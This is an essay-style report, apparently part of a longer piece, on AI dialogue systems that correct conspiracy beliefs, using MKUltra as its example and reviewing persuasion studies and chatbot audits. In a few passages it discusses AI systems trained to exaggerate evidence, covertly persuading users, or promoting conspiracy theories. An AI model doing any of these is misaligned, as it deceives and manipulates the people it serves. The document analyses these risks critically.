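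Ratings moved towards the AI's position by 10.6 points after hedged answers, 15.6 after plain ones and 13.2 after emphatic ones. Plain answers also made people more likely than hedged ones to switch sides completely, but emphatic answers did not. Wu and colleagues compared each tone with the hedged one, so the advantage of plain over emphatic wording is less certain. More detail added about 3.7 points. (Strictly, this is the estimate for hedged answers, but they found no significant sign that the benefit of detail depended on tone.)

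Hedging reduced the effect by about a third. Because the factual answers were all correct, hedging them left people less accurate than they could have been. It seems sensible for a system to state documented facts plainly and hedge only the uncertain claims, but nobody has tested this approach.

Participants also misread which side the AI was on in nearly 10% of cases. The AI should therefore begin by telling the man where they agree and disagree. It agrees that MKUltra took place, that the CIA hid it, and that part of it continued under another name, but it doesn't think there is good evidence of a successor today.

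Then it addresses each of his reasons. It points out that the old files don't show what the CIA is doing now, and grants that a lack of documents proves less when an agency has destroyed its records. But thousands of pages of financial records survived and became public in 1977, which shows how hard it is to erase all trace of a large programme. The AI can also explain that hospital records, dates or accounts from other patients would make the podcast guest's story more credible.

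The AI should also avoid facts that sound impressive but prove little. For example, in 1976 President Ford banned intelligence agencies from testing drugs on people without their written consent. This fact is specific and easy to check, but it does little to show that secret testing stopped, because an agency willing to run a secret programme would also be willing to break the ban.

We can estimate how far the man's rating should fall. Suppose there is a 95% chance that no proof would have come out by now if there is no successor, and a 50% chance if there is a well-hidden one. His confidence should then fall from 85% to 75%. Suppose he had also thought the old files made a present programme four times as likely, and now accepts that they make it only twice as likely. That halves his odds and lowers his confidence to 60%.

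Most experiments would still count him as a believer, even though he has responded as well as the evidence allows. To bring his confidence below 50%, the AI would have to exaggerate the evidence. Developers who train a system to maximise the fall in belief would be training it to exaggerate.

### Disclosing the aim and knowing when to stop

In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably change the effect, which is fairly good evidence that disclosure preserves most of it. Naming the company behind the AI may reduce the effect more. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, *@Grok Is This True?* found that when people knew which model had written a fact-check, their reactions split along party lines for Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, but not for Perplexity, another AI service.

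Disclosure is especially important for the man in the example because he believes that a government agency secretly tampers with people's minds. An AI that secretly tried to change his mind would be behaving much like the programme he fears, and if he found out, he would have good reason to trust it less. The AI should tell him at the start that it will argue against any part of his claim that it thinks is wrong, and that he can end the conversation at any time.

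There is little direct evidence about when a system should stop trying to change someone's belief. Belief tended to fall less in conversations with more moral and political claims, but this finding is only correlational. A stronger argument comes from the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which people moved 10.9 points towards whichever side the AI took on opinion statements, compared with 15.4 points on factual statements. The AI argued for and against the opinions equally often, so the movement on them can't have been towards the truth. A system therefore can't rely on resistance to show that it has moved from facts to values, because it may still be persuading people.

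Once the man accepts that no public evidence shows a successor, he may say that an agency with this history should never be allowed to keep secrets. The AI can tell him that people who agree on all the facts still disagree about this, and then stop arguing. It should also stop if he insists that a perfectly hidden programme is possible, because he is right and the AI has no further evidence against it.

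### Correcting a belief without improving judgement

Someone who leaves this conversation with a more reasonable view of MKUltra may be no better at judging the next podcast guest's claims. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, following 67 people from the United States and Britain over four weeks.

At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four headlines with pictures were real or fake. They discussed each one with GPT-4o for up to nine rounds and judged it again, then judged new headlines without the AI. GPT-4o could search the web and had instructions to change people's minds if they were wrong. The researchers had already removed the 6 headlines out of 55 that it misjudged, so participants discussed only headlines it had judged correctly.

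People's accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the AI's help. But when they judged new items alone afterwards, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, and almost all of the decline was on fake items. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they talked to the AI, was 6.8 points lower in week 4, with an interval from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher.

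This is fairly good evidence that people learned little, because the interval allows only a tiny improvement. It is weaker evidence that the AI made them worse, because no group did the same task without AI, and boredom or harder items could explain the decline. Accuracy also fell more clearly just after the conversations than at the start of the sessions, which suggests tiredness or temporary reliance on the AI rather than a lost skill. One participant wrote that the AI had done the checking, "so I was fairly passive in this process".

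Perhaps people would learn more if they did some of the reasoning themselves. In Rani and colleagues' study, when the AI asked more guiding questions, people tended to be better at spotting fakes on their own afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). The study examined many such strategies, so this could be chance. In the MKUltra conversation, before listing the possibilities itself, the AI could ask the man what he would expect to find if the podcast guest's story were true. He could then ask the same question about other stories.

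A system can also make its own answers easier to check. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes an experiment in which an AI gave 477 people false health information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy. People found the AI more credible when it was more conversational. A warning icon wasn't enough to make them sceptical. Trust fell only among those who clicked a button to verify the answer, though some of them may already have had doubts. Debunking dialogues worked about as well when the AI dropped most of its friendliness, so designers can probably make a system less chatty without making it much less effective at correcting beliefs.

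### What ordinary chatbots do

Most people who wonder about a conspiracy theory will ask an ordinary chatbot, which answers without first asking why they believe it. In *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2026) posed as casually curious users and asked seven chatbots scripted questions about nine conspiracy theories. The chatbots responded with contrary facts to 73% of neutral questions and 78% of questions that assumed the theory was true.

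The chatbots responded very differently to questions about conspiracy theories. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash avoided 36 of the questions with stock replies. Grok-2 Mini often presented the theory and the evidence against it as equally credible, especially in its "Fun Mode". The chatbots opposed theories about race and the September 11 attacks more firmly than those about the assassination of President Kennedy, on which they all tended to be non-committal. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that companies add safeguards for particular topics, and recommend teaching chatbots to recognise conspiratorial questioning on any subject.

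That could help with new theories, but a chatbot that opposed every suspicious question would mislead people about MKUltra. FitzGerald and colleagues note that many questions about the Kennedy assassination are still open. A better chatbot would be firm about what investigators have established and tentative about the rest.

The researchers collected these answers between October and December 2024, so all seven chatbots are now about two years old. They also asked scripted questions and didn't argue back, which a committed believer would probably do. Later audits tested newer models, mostly on recent news:

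- NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots in January 2026 on ten false claims in the news. They repeated the claims more than 28% of the time.
- Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* put 2,100 news questions to six chatbots in February 2026. Many got over 90% right on multiple-choice questions, but they did much worse when a question's premise was slightly off.
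- NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in July 2026 with 30 questions based on false Russian, Chinese and Iranian stories. Six chatbots debunked them about three quarters of the time, and failed less often than ordinary search results did.

These percentages can't be read as a trend, because the auditors used different questions and scoring. NPR counted some mixed answers as failures, including one from Meta AI that repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers and included doubts about it only in the sixth paragraph. Companies also complain that auditors don't test what the public uses. Google told the British fact-checking charity Full Fact that its test used outdated models through a channel meant for developers.

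AI systems' sensitivity to the premises of a question is the most worrying result for correcting beliefs, because people who believe a theory often build it into their questions. Someone who asks why the CIA restarted MKUltra, for example, assumes that it did. A purpose-built system avoids part of this problem by restating the question as a claim and checking that claim before answering.

### Testing the system on true beliefs as well as false ones

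An experiment that includes only false beliefs can't distinguish a system that corrects errors from one that makes people doubt everything. To tell them apart, researchers would also recruit people who hold true beliefs that sound equally suspicious, such as that the CIA ran MKUltra. Independent experts would decide beforehand which claims are true, and the system wouldn't receive their verdicts. Half of each group, chosen at random, would talk to the system, and the other half would have a control conversation.

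Suppose two systems had these effects relative to control, in points on a 100-point scale:

| | False beliefs | True beliefs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | −13 | −10 | 3 |
| System B | −9 | −1 | 8 |

System A lowers belief in false claims by 13 points and in true claims by 10, so only 3 points of its effect depend on the claim being false, and the other 10 reflect general doubt. System B has a smaller effect on false beliefs but is much better at distinguishing them from true ones. Any comparison that used only false beliefs would rank System A higher.

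How much harm System A does depends on what people bring to it. If a share p of their beliefs is true, their ratings move closer to the truth by an average of

System A: 13(1 − p) − 10p = 13 − 23p

System B: 9(1 − p) − p = 9 − 10p.

If one belief in ten is true, System A improves accuracy by 10.7 points and System B by 8. If more than about 31% are true, System B does better, and if more than 57% are true, System A makes people less accurate on average. A system could therefore do well in experiments on conspiracy theories, which are mostly false, but make people less accurate when used as a general fact-checker.

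If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, researchers need about 200 people in each of the test's four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting System B's 8-point difference. They need about 1,400 per group to detect System A's 3-point difference.

Participants should rate the same claims again after a month or two, because the system's effect might last for true beliefs but fade quickly for false ones. They should also judge some new claims then, without help. Another group could read a good leaflet instead, to test whether the conversation adds enough to justify the effort. The researchers should include some true claims that people doubt, because a system that follows the evidence should raise people's ratings of them.

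### Objections

Even with a good test, somebody has to decide which claims are false, and experts often disagree. In *@Grok Is This True?*, human fact-checkers gave matching ratings to posts on X only 64% of the time. The Grok bot agreed with them 54.5% of the time and the Perplexity bot 57.7%. Defenders of debunking systems can reply that current events are harder to judge than the moon landing, and that a system can label a claim unsettled and show its sources. This answers much of the objection, but a mistake in a widely used model can still reach everyone who asks, not just one fact-checker's readers. The model's operators would need a public way to report and correct errors.

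Another objection concerns consent. In the standard experiments, researchers didn't tell participants that the AI had been instructed to persuade them. Disclosure doesn't seem to make the AI much less persuasive, so a public system has little excuse for hiding its purpose. People who would refuse the conversation if they knew its purpose are a harder case, because their beliefs may do the most harm. But persuading them covertly would take away their choice and justify their distrust, so it seems better to accept that the system will not reach them.

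A more serious worry is that an AI can promote conspiracy theories about as well as it refutes them unless it is limited to accurate claims. When Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments on this, people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the AI argued. In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale after the AI argued against a theory, and by 0.52 after it argued for one. Successful debunking might therefore make users easier for another AI to mislead. Refusing to build debunking systems wouldn't remove the danger, since ordinary chatbots can already persuade people. Limiting chatbots to accurate claims and getting people used to checking their answers would help more.

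Finally, believers may never use a system designed to prove them wrong. Most visitors to the public debunking website left without finishing a conversation. But many people ask AI about claims they see online. *Fact-check?* (2026) cites a count of 1,555,275 English-language fact-check requests made to Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. People who asked Grok leaned Republican, and those who asked Perplexity leaned Democratic.

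Some of these users only wanted to mock the person who had posted the claim, and someone who asks whether a post is true may already doubt it. In the headline experiment, people who chose to see the AI's fact-checks became more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones, though they may already have differed from the other participants. Because people already ask chatbots about such claims, a separate debunking website may be unnecessary. Companies could build the same steps into existing chatbots, so that someone who asks about MKUltra gets the documented history, a clear statement of what nobody has shown, and a question about why they think it continues.
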